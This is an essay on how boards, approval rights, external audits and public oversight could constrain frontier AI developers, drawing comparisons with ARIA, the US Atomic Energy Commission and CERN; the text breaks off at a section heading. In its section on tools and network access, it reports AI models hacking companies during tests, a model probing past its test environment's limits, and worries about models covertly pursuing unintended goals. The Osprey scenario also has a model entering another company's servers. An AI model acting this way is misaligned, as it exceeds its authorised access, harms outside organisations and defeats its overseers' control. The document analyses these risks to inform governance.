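# Board design and external audit for organisations developing frontier AI

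## Which decisions need constraining, and who can constrain them

A frontier developer trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The main examples here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, Meta and xAI also train advanced models. Some of these models have, or may soon have, dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as advanced cyber attack or help with biological weapons. The developer's managers make most decisions about such a model, and board design and external audit are two ways of constraining them. Board design concerns who appoints the people at the top of an organisation, what purpose they must serve and which actions need their consent. In an external audit, an independent outside body uses non-public information to test an organisation's claims and practices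 against stated criteria.

Companies, charities and state agencies have long had boards and auditors, but AI has been audited less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Five decisions

Outsiders mostly see one decision, the release of a model. Developers also decide whether to start or resume a large training run, whether to use a model internally, whether to give it tools or network access, and when to restart after an incident. A control that applies only at release can miss these other four decisions.

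The first decisions that need constraining concern training. A training run produces the model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned, and somebody could steal them once they exist. The model may also act during training, because in reinforcement learning (RL) it attempts tasks by trial and error and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of August 2026, acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. The company had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had similarly delayed the start of pretraining (the initial training stage) for its next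 model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it is using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to set up computing systems that better protect the weights.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal use, or internal deployment, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally first, because AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, and whoever automates that labour first pulls further ahead. Some systems may never be released, in which case a check at release would never take place. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report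 a debate about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

One danger of internal use is that a flawed model helps to build its successor. Stix and colleagues worry about a model that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend while it does their research. Models already help with this research. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

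Tools and network access change what a model can do by itself. A model that only returns text needs a person to carry out any harm, whereas a model with a code interpreter and an internet connection may not. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what happened in 2026:

- OpenAI attributed an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to its own AI, which had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.
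- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- Meta said that a misconfiguration during a security test had given its Muse model access to the internet, and the model hacked another company.
- Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its cyber capabilities.

Three of these four cases involve tests, and Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. In July 2026 OpenAI also described a new model that often kept looking for ways around the limits of its test environment when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

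*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several ways to release a model, including gradual release, access limited to approved users and hosted access, each suited to a different level of risk. Leaving all scrutiny until release is a problem partly because by then the developer has spent the money and may have promised a date. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Release may also be irreversible, since a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them.

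The decision to restart work gets the least attention, though it can be the hardest to judge, because someone has to determine when the fault is fixed. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving Astra, then an unreleased model, and for other cyber-related work. A significant number of training and evaluation workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work. A release check would not have covered any of this, because no public release was involved.

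Controls this early hold up useful research along with dangerous work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is both infeasible and undesirable, though as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in the answer. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to highly advanced systems, partly to avoid hindering ordinary innovation. This limit seems right, because a board that had to approve every experiment would soon approve them all without reading the proposals.

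### Why managers need a check

Managers (the agents) act on behalf of others (the principals) who know less than they do, which economists call a principal–agent problem. Frontier developers present a second problem, because much of the harm they could cause would fall on people outside the company.

Outsiders know far less than the companies do. Gemini's break-ins took place in May 2026, and by KTVU's account Google disclosed them in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. Good news is no easier to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its training run, and that nobody outside will see the run begin. It concedes one piece of corroboration: in the registration statement for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, Anthropic had told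 investors of a delay of more than a month. Amodei admitted in his September essay that, in the long safety documents his company publishes, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A developer that releases a model early keeps the revenue and its lead over rivals. If the model then helps someone attack a hospital, the company may face lawsuits and lose customers, but patients suffer the injuries, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what the company could pay. Competition makes this worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the training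 delay, but this is weak evidence that markets tolerate caution because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

None of this assumes bad faith, since honest managers who believe in their own model are also poor judges of it. Brundage and colleagues give as much weight to groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

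### The chain of authority

Someone has to oversee the managers, and the law arranges those who could do so in a chain. The chain starts with the statute, charter, certificate of incorporation or trust deed that creates an organisation and states its purpose and powers. This founding document fixes the legal form, which determines whom the people in charge must serve.

An ordinary company has stockholders, who own it and hope to profit. A nonprofit has no owners entitled to its profits and must spend what it earns on its stated purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC), which falls between the two, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. A trustee holds property or powers for the benefit of others, or for a purpose, and may not use them for private gain. Directors and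 trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards those they serve. A public body is an organisation that a government creates or owns to carry out a public function, often at some distance from ministers.

The appointing body chooses the directors. In an ordinary company this is the stockholders, and in a public body it is often a minister. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake, elects a majority of the board.

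The board is the group of directors with formal charge of the organisation. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the usual powers of a start-up's board as hiring and firing senior managers, approving budgets and pay, and giving guidance on long-term strategy. A board may delegate part of its work to a committee of a few directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt the release of a model. Management is at the bottom of the chain of authority and does nearly all the work, including testing for dangerous capabilities. Many developers also have a safety framework, a written policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards and decisions.

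Those higher up this chain have authority over those below, but they rely for information on the people they are meant to restrain, so they also need checks that do not depend on those people. Some organisations have an internal audit unit, which checks risk controls and reports to the board independently of the managers it checks. External audit and reporting to the public, officials or parliaments provide further checks from outside the organisation.

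An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can write a working cyber attack. An auditor also checks whether the company tested the right version of the model, whether the result reached the board and whether the promised safeguards exist. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" more broadly, for any analysis of a model or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for confirming a specific claim. They want audits to cover how a company uses its models internally and how it makes safety decisions, and they propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give.

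Reporting is the less burdensome check, but developers report least about their internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public are ill-equipped to measure or govern the risks of this use because they have so little information about them.

### Four strengths of control

A place in the chain tells us little until we know what its holder can do. The powers come in four strengths.

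The weakest constraint is a duty to explain, which lets managers decide as they like but makes them give their reasons. Some rules already require this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites European guidance under which companies must report why they went ahead with a deployment. Having to write down their reasons disciplines people somewhat, but they still choose which facts to include. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

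Someone with a right to information does not have to rely on the facts the manager chooses to share. They can ask for test results, read the minutes and interview staff. They still cannot stop anything themselves, and must find someone with the power to do so.

An approval right prevents an action from going ahead without the holder's consent. It is the only one of the four that blocks a particular decision in advance, so it suits decisions that could cause irreversible harm. Approval rights are also common in business, and Fan and Nguyen note that venture capital investors often hold vetoes over certain major company actions. The wording matters, because a right to approve "release" does not cover training or internal use. An approval right is of little use without a right to information, since the holder is then consenting to whatever managers choose to describe.

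The last power is to replace the decision-maker. This is formally the strongest power, and fear of it may be enough to make managers behave well. But it is blunt in practice, and a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to keep him out. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. As Fan and Nguyen recount, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. He was back within five days, under a reconstituted board.

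### One model through the chain

Suppose a developer, a public benefit corporation with a board safety committee, is two-thirds of the way through training a model called Osprey. Engineers test a saved copy and find that it can identify unknown flaws in well-defended software and write working attacks on them, which its predecessor could not do.

Something close to this happened in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements.

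On the first day, only Osprey's engineers and their managers know about the result. If the safety framework requires them to notify the committee, it learns of the result within days. If the committee also has a right to information, it can ask for the raw results and question the engineers in private. Osprey must now make the first decision, whether to continue training. A committee with the right to approve training can pause the run until the weights are secure, but a committee that can approve only release can do no more than advise.

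Managers then propose to let staff use Osprey to write code. A release veto does not apply, because no customers would use it. But internal use still carries risk. OpenAI has written of Astra that the risk of the model itself taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as external deployment. The board could require its consent before internal use begins, or insist that an outside evaluator examine the model first.

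The evaluators want to know how far Osprey's skill extends, so they ask for network access to make the test realistic. This request looks routine but may be the most dangerous in the story. Few boards would expect to decide the settings of a test, so the practical control is a rule approved in advance, with internal audit checking that staff follow it. Suppose staff don't follow it, and a misconfigured connection lets Osprey into another company's servers before managers shut the test down.

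Someone who did not run the test should now have to confirm the repair before a restart. An external auditor can compare the company's account with its logs to check whether the committee heard the truth. A duty to report means that officials learn of the incident, and they may know of similar cases elsewhere. If managers ask to release Osprey some months later, the committee can refuse or allow a version for a few approved security firms.

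Suppose, finally, that the chief executive had known of the first test result and kept it from the committee. An approval right is useless against a danger its holder doesn't know about. The board can dismiss the chief executive, and if the directors were complicit, the appointing body can replace them, but by then Osprey has already been inside another company's servers.

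## How statutes, public auditors and parliaments bind public bodies

Governments own laboratories that handle plutonium and dangerous pathogens, and the ministers in charge can follow that work no better than a company's directors can follow the training of a model. Britain's controls on such bodies developed to track public money, because Parliament votes the funds and wants to know who spent them, on what and with whose permission. British public bodies must therefore account much more strictly for their spending than for the hazards of their work. The United States, which had atomic weapons plants and reactors to control, went further on hazards, but only after several failures.

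### From the Act to the hearing

An Act of Parliament usually creates a public body and lists its functions. Courts can quash decisions that fall outside that list. The body's managers cannot change the Act, whereas a company's directors and stockholders can usually vote to amend their certificate of incorporation.

The Act also sets out who appoints the board. Usually a minister appoints the chair and the other non-executive members (those who do not work in the body day to day) and can remove them. The minister's department also tends to provide most of the money, so an "arm's length" body can have limited independence from the minister.

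Parliament holds one named person, the accounting officer, accountable for a public body's money. In a government department this is normally the permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. In other organisations it is the chief executive or equivalent, according to a guide by ICAEW, an accountancy institute. The department's accounting officer must also make sure that its arm's-length bodies have adequate systems for governance and financial management, as the National Audit Office (2016) explains. Two people are therefore accountable for such a body's controls, and neither can use a board's collective decision as an excuse.

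An accounting officer also serves a minister, who may want something that breaks the standards in HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*. The official can then ask for a "ministerial direction", a written instruction, and the minister takes responsibility for the decision. A direction doesn't block the decision, but it leaves a record that is awkward for the minister to explain later. This safeguard works only if officials are willing to ask for a direction. The National Audit Office concluded in 2016 that accounting officers needed to exercise their responsibility to Parliament more explicitly and transparently. Formal written assessments of proposals are now a critical part of the Treasury's controls.

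Accounting officers need the Treasury's authority for everything they spend. The Treasury gives most of this authority in advance, in a letter that sets limits for different types of spending, and accounting officers must ask for approval of each proposal above those limits. HM Treasury (2026) reminded accounting officers in April that it cannot delegate decisions on "novel, contentious or repercussive" spending (repercussive spending sets a precedent that could cost the government money elsewhere), so they must ask for approval of such spending whatever the amount.

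After the year ends, the Comptroller and Auditor General examines the accounts. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers' money* (2016) explains that this official is an officer of the House of Commons and leads the National Audit Office, the public auditor for central government. The prime minister proposes a candidate with the agreement of the Public Accounts Committee's chair, and the Commons votes on the appointment, which is for a single ten-year term. Ministers therefore cannot switch to a more lenient auditor after an audit they dislike. The current holder, Gareth Davies, has written that his teams audit about 400 organisations and £1.1 trillion a year. Global Government Forum's *NAO identifies 'weaknesses in getting basics right' in UK government annual accounts* reports that their 2024–25 audits had produced 138 recommendations to 17 major departments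 by the end of 2025.

Once a minister has laid the certified accounts before Parliament, anyone can read them. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs whose chair by convention comes from the opposition, can then question the officials responsible. HM Treasury's *Public Money and Accountability to Parliament* (2013) describes the usual cycle. The National Audit Office publishes a study, and the committee questions the accounting officer about it and writes its own report. The government replies in a document called a Treasury Minute, and departments later update the committee on outstanding recommendations.

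Parliament's committee can embarrass an official in public, but it cannot dismiss one or cancel a project. No single overseer has all four strengths of control. The committee mostly uses the duty to explain, the auditor has a right to information, the Treasury has a right of approval, and the minister can replace the board.

### What the auditors examine

In the annual financial audit, the auditor checks whether the accounts are true and fair and whether the body spent the money for the purposes Parliament intended, which auditors call regularity. The auditor also carries out value-for-money examinations to assess whether the body used its resources with economy, efficiency and effectiveness. The Comptroller chooses the subjects of these examinations, but the National Audit Act 1983 bars the Comptroller from questioning the merits of a policy's objectives, even when examining effectiveness.

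A public body can account properly for its money and still waste it, and scrutiny of such waste tends to come late. ITPro's *UK government urged to take stakes in publicly-funded tech firms* reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public research funder, cancelled funding for its airborne laboratory five years after deciding to upgrade it, by which time it had spent £46 million of a £49 million budget. The committee also thought UKRI should have realised sooner that the plans of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which supports research facilities, were unaffordable.

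Parliamentary scrutiny doesn't always push public bodies towards caution. In *UK could be left on sidelines of global tech race*, the Public Accounts Committee criticised UKRI for being "far too cautious" about intellectual property and urged it to take more shares in the companies it funds. MPs who want a return on public money may well ask a research body to move faster.

An auditor can establish that a laboratory bought an air filter, and perhaps that it paid too much, but neither kind of audit can certify that the filter stops a virus. A public body can therefore meet all its financial duties while running unsafe experiments. In Britain, technical inspectors such as the Health and Safety Executive check safety under separate laws and have powers to stop dangerous work.

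MPs sometimes raise safety problems when they examine a public body's accounts. *Drift at the MoD*, the Public Accounts Committee's June 2026 report on the Ministry of Defence's accounts, covered the Ajax armoured vehicle after 33 soldiers had reported symptoms from operating it. The ministry maintained that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it correctly, and it now expected them to do maintenance checks every time they stopped. The committee thought this was unreasonable for soldiers in combat and asked the ministry to justify it. The request was a good one, but it came after soldiers had fallen ill, and the committee had no power to take the vehicle out of service.

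The same report describes a worse failure. Nuclear programmes cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, 18% of the defence budget. Parliament had funded them for years, but MPs could not properly scrutinise the spending because the information was too sensitive. The Public Accounts Committee had long asked for a way to examine it and understood that the government would now set one up, but was still pressing the ministry to say how and when.

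### The Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The UK Parliament deliberately loosened the standard model when it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative science and was inspired by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA conduct, commission or support almost any kind of scientific research. ARIA must "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the United Kingdom, but this obligation is mild because ARIA can consider a benefit and still decide against pursuing it.

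The Act also allows ARIA to give particular weight to the potential of research that "carries a high risk of failure". Failure here means that an experiment doesn't work, not that it hurts someone. Under the risk policy in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), ARIA accepts high risk in its scientific results but only low risk in health and safety, security and the environment. The Act doesn't require ARIA to make this distinction.

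The Secretary of State, the minister responsible, appoints the chair and most of the non-executive members, who must outnumber the executives. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser has a seat by right. The government chose the first chief executive, but the chair now appoints the chief executive and other executive members, after consulting the non-executives. These appointments need the minister's consent, which the minister may refuse only on national security grounds. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five years each.

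The same division applies to removal. The minister may remove an executive member only for reasons of national security, but may remove most non-executives on any grounds the minister considers appropriate. A minister who disliked the chief executive's choice of programmes would have to replace the chair with someone who might press for different ones.

The minister's main power over ARIA's decisions concerns national security. Under section 5, the minister may give ARIA directions about how it exercises its functions if this seems "necessary or expedient in the interests of national security", and ARIA must obey. The UK Parliament did not include a similar power for public safety. A minister who feared that a funded experiment might injure people, but saw no threat to national security, would have to attach conditions to ARIA's grants or rely on general safety law. The minister must know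 enough to request information about ARIA, but ARIA must then supply it even if it owes someone else a duty of confidence, with exceptions for data protection and legal privilege.

These limits on ministers are hard to undo. Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA within ten years of the Act, and after that they would need the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

ARIA follows the usual pattern for audit and reporting. Its chief executive is its accounting officer, the Comptroller and Auditor General audits it, and the minister lays its accounts and annual report before Parliament. In the certificate for 2025–26, the Comptroller gave a clean opinion on the financial statements and on regularity. The audit fee was £70,000. The Comptroller also read the rest of the annual report for material inconsistencies with the accounts and found none, but this check does not verify what ARIA wrote about its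 science.

Kathleen Fisher, the accounting officer who signed the report, took over on 2 February 2026, two months before the financial year ended. For the earlier part of the year, she relied on a handover, board papers and internal audit findings. A private firm, Forvis Mazars, does ARIA's internal audit. It produced four reports that year, on the diversity of job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring and partnerships. None was about hazards in the research itself. The firm found the overall framework of control adequate and effective.

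That leaves the board and its ethics committee. The board met four times in the year, and the Chief Scientific Adviser attended two of the meetings. Under ARIA's framework, the ethics committee is meant to consider ethical and social risks three times a year, but it met twice. It can review programmes and make recommendations. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, told MPs in September 2025 that the board stays out of individual programmes, and that ARIA would probably achieve much less if the board got involved in them.

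### Climate cooling and the right to say stop

ARIA's programme of research into ways of lowering the Earth's temperature strained these arrangements and drew a public backlash. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, described the programme's controls to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). An oversight committee of outside experts reviewed every proposal that ARIA meant to fund and could ask for any information about the projects. Its members could also raise concerns publicly at any time without permission.

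Allison Gardner, an MP, asked whether ARIA's experts could say "stop". They could not. Gur argued that a committee with that power would have to be conservative and would settle on the lowest common denominator, which would defeat the point of an agency set up to back contrarian ideas. This is a fair argument about which science to fund, where a bad grant wastes only money, but it is weaker when the worry is irreversible harm. ARIA could, for example, have given its experts a veto over outdoor experiments and let programme directors choose the ideas. Still, experts with full information who can speak freely are a stronger check than many boards have, and the arrangement costs little.

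At the same hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kit Malthouse, an MP, asked what stopped ARIA's programme directors, who award large grants, from leaving to join an organisation they had funded. There was no such restriction yet, but Gur said that a policy was being prepared and that he planned to have it ready for the next board meeting. Malthouse also established that ARIA draws its money under a single approved business case, so neither the department nor the Treasury approves each programme. MPs learned this in a few minutes of questioning, and an audit certificate would not have included it.

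The public has weaker rights to request information. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone request documents from the public authorities it covers, but ARIA is not one of them. The amendments in Schedule 3 of ARIA's own Act list the agency separately from bodies that freedom of information law covers. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister, defended the exemption on the grounds that ARIA is small, has limited capacity to handle requests, and already publishes its contracts and funding recipients (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reports that the government had released its internal discussions of the exemption only after the information watchdog ruled against it.

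The exemption does not cover environmental information, which people have a right to request under separate regulations. Someone used these regulations to ask ARIA about climate cooling. ARIA first sent a link to its website and then, on review, copies of the project proposals. The Commissioner accepted that ARIA probably held nothing more at the time and rejected the complaint (Information Commissioner's Office, *Advanced Research & Invention Agency*, 2026). People cannot use the regulations to request information about ARIA's AI programmes, for example, unless it concerns the environment.

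ARIA's funding of US firms has also tested the Act's mild wording on national benefit. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, found that one American-owned recipient had set up its British arm three weeks before its ARIA deal began, and that a venture capital firm received £10.9 million a day after incorporating a British subsidiary. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams in the UK and that contracts protect the benefits of the rest. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, said it was unclear how such awards met the Act's aims. A House of Lords committee pressed Fisher on similar partnerships in September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). Journalists and MPs can ask whether an award honours the Act, but they have little to enforce because the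 duty is only to "have regard" to national benefit.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and its overseers

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the wartime bomb programme under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The President appointed its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Because Congress could not debate most of the work in the open, it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

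The Commission had to keep the Joint Committee "fully" and "currently" informed, so it could not report only what made it look good, and it had to report while decisions were still open, which an annual report cannot do. Because the Commission had to provide this information unasked, members did not have to guess what to ask for, as a British minister must with ARIA. The Joint Committee could also put pressure on the Commission because, unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both houses, and it came to control the legislation authorising the Commission's spending.

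Few legislatures have known so much about a secret programme, but most of the committee's members shared the Commission's enthusiasm for reactors and pressed it to build them faster. They also held nearly all the information, so sceptics elsewhere in Congress had little evidence to draw on.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors for safety. These duties soon came into conflict over a novel reactor planned near Detroit. In June 1956 the Commission's panel of outside safety advisers reported that it had too little evidence to be confident about the reactor. The Commission still issued a construction permit that August and refused to publish the report. Mazuzan and Walker recount the episode in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation.

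Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, objected to the secrecy, and in this case Congress corrected the fault quickly. In 1957 it wrote the advisory panel into law, required it to review every application for a power reactor and made its reports public. The Supreme Court upheld the Detroit permit in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and part of the fuel melted, though without a significant release of radioactivity. The accident makes the Commission's confidence in 1956 look unjustified, though it doesn't prove that the advisers' particular doubts were right.

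Publishing the advice did not remove the conflict of interest. The Commission separated its regulatory staff from its promotional staff in 1961, but the same five commissioners still oversaw both. In public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories questioned whether the emergency cooling systems in commercial reactors would work as the Commission assumed. By then, critics were arguing that an agency that measures its success in new reactors sets back its own goal whenever it refuses a licence, and that the same agency also decides which safety experiments to fund.

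Congress accepted this in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which abolished the Commission. The Act gave licensing and safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research, development and weapons production to a separate agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. It also gave the regulator its own research office, so that the regulator would not depend entirely on the promoters' experiments. Congress dissolved the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among ordinary committees.

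The separation was worth making, but it did not change attitudes immediately. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found signs that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from the old agency.

### A board that can only recommend

The 1974 reform also left out the weapons plants. The Department of Energy owned them, hired contractors to run them and judged for itself whether they were safe. By the late 1980s several had serious safety problems, and in 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to watch them from outside. The Board has up to five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. They must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party.

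The Board cannot fine anyone or shut a plant. Its main power is to make a recommendation that the Secretary of Energy must answer in public, and the law sets out the steps:

1. The Board sends the Secretary a draft for comment, and then issues the recommendation and publishes it.
2. The Secretary has 45 days, which the Board can extend, to accept or reject it in whole or in part, and must publish the answer.
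3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the Board may reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary must then publish a final decision with reasons and report it to Congress.
4. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan for carrying it out. It should finish within a year of the plan or explain the delay to Congress.

When the Board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, its recommendation also goes to the President, who decides. To reject the experts' advice, the Secretary must state the reasons. This is more demanding than the usual duty to explain, because the experts choose the subject and the Secretary must respond by a deadline.

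A department can accept a recommendation and still be late in carrying it out. In 1994 the Board warned about plutonium and other materials left in tanks, pipes and temporary containers when weapons production stopped, and it urged the department to put them into safer forms within set periods. The Secretary accepted the recommendation, but six years later much of the work was behind schedule, and the Board issued another on the same subject. Faster progress would have needed money and priority, which the Board could not provide.

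The Board also depends on access. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the Board's access to some facilities, staff and information. The Board objected, and in December 2019 Congress rewrote the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access". The department replaced its order the following year. This worked because the Board's powers came from a statute that Congress was willing to amend. An overseer whose access rested on an agreement with the department would have had to negotiate to restore it.

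### CERN's council of states

People who want a publicly owned AI developer often name CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border of France and Switzerland, as a model. CERN answers to several governments. Its founding treaty, which European states signed in 1953, limits it to research of a "pure scientific and fundamental character", bars work for military requirements and requires it to make its results generally available. Neither its managers nor any one government can quietly turn the laboratory to another purpose.

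A Council governs CERN. Each member state sends up to two delegates and has one vote, whatever its financial contribution. The Council sets policy, approves the programme and, by a two-thirds majority, adopts the budget. It also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General, each by a vote of two-thirds of all members. No single minister can give the Director-General orders, though CERN would certainly listen to a large contributor that threatened to leave.

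The Council also appoints external auditors, usually from a member country's state audit office. They examine the accounts and report to the Council, which publishes the audited results. Despite these annual audits, the delegates were shocked in 2001 when managers disclosed that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction, would cost hundreds of millions of Swiss francs more than planned. The Council set up an external review under the physicist Robert Aymar. The review reported in 2002 that CERN's control of costs was weak, and the laboratory began tracking spending against progress more closely.

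Like Britain, CERN handles hazards through other channels. When some people feared that the collider might create dangerous black holes, CERN had a group of physicists, most of whom worked there, assess the risk. They concluded in 2008 that there was no danger. The Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists that advises the Council, then reviewed and endorsed their report. For radiation, CERN relies on national inspectors, who need its agreement to enter because an intergovernmental organisation has immunities that a company lacks. Under terms that France, Switzerland and CERN agreed in 2010, the two countries' safety authorities examine the laboratory's radiation protection together.

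## What a developer's founding documents require, and who can enforce them

An organisation's stated purpose constrains its board only if the wording rules something out and somebody outside the board can enforce it. CERN's founding treaty bars military work, and CERN's managers cannot amend it. Most frontier developers are companies with much broader purposes, and the people bound by those purposes can often change them.

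### What a purpose clause can do

Most companies' certificates of incorporation allow any lawful business. A more specific purpose gives directors a legal answer to stockholders who accuse them of wasting money by turning down a profitable opportunity. Directors may also be obliged to pursue that purpose, in which case someone can sue them for neglecting it.

Broad wording weakens that obligation. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. One director could cite this mission to justify holding a model back, and another to justify releasing it early so that more people can use it. The OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles, adds that the organisation must be "on the cutting edge" of AI to be effective, which favours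 moving fast. A judge would struggle to determine when a model had stopped benefiting humanity, whereas a delegate to CERN's Council can tell whether the laboratory has accepted a military contract.

Judges also usually defer to directors' business decisions if the directors informed themselves and had nothing to gain personally. The law on public benefit corporations extends this deference to decisions about the public benefit.

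### Delaware's duty to balance

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form Delaware created in 2013. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires directors to balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and the stated public benefit, but does not rank the three.

A director satisfies this duty if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not generally count as a conflict of interest here. Under the law, directors also do not owe a duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the benefit.

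Suppose the board of Osprey's developer must choose between releasing the model now and spending three months on safeguards, a delay that would lose the company a large customer. The directors read the test results, discuss them for an afternoon and vote to release. Anyone challenging the decision would have to show that no sensible person could have agreed with it, which is nearly impossible if a rival is about to release something similar. If the board had voted to delay, it would have had the same protection against stockholders who wanted the revenue. The duty to balance therefore allows the board to be cautious but does not require it to be.

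Few people could bring the challenge anyway. Section 367 allows a suit over balancing only from stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the shares trade on a national exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 valued the company at about $500 billion, so stockholders would have needed about $10 billion of its shares to sue. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 reduced its threshold to $2 million, which many investors could meet, but they would still have to want to sue their own company for taking too little care with the public.

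If a developer's model helped someone attack a hospital, the patients could sue for their injuries under other laws, but they would have no standing to enforce the developer's duty to balance. Only stockholders would have recourse if an ordinary public benefit corporation grossly disregarded its mission, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates.

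Stockholders can also vote to remove the purpose. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote for this, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the certificate requires a larger one.

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, may have shown how little attention such a change attracts. Musk started it in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a similar legal form. In August 2025 CNBC reported, citing state records, that xAI had given up this status by May 2024. Two documents from 2025 seem to contradict the report. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued in March, referred to xAI as a public benefit corporation, and so did a letter that OpenAI's lawyers sent to California's attorney general in May. But the court was summarising Musk's own account of how he had started the company, and the lawyers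 cited no state filing on its legal status. The state's records are better evidence, so CNBC's report is probably right. If it is, OpenAI's lawyers had apparently not noticed the change a year later, even though they were fighting Musk in court and had reason to embarrass him. A listed company could not do this so quietly, because it would have to put the change to a public stockholder vote.

### What a charity's purpose adds

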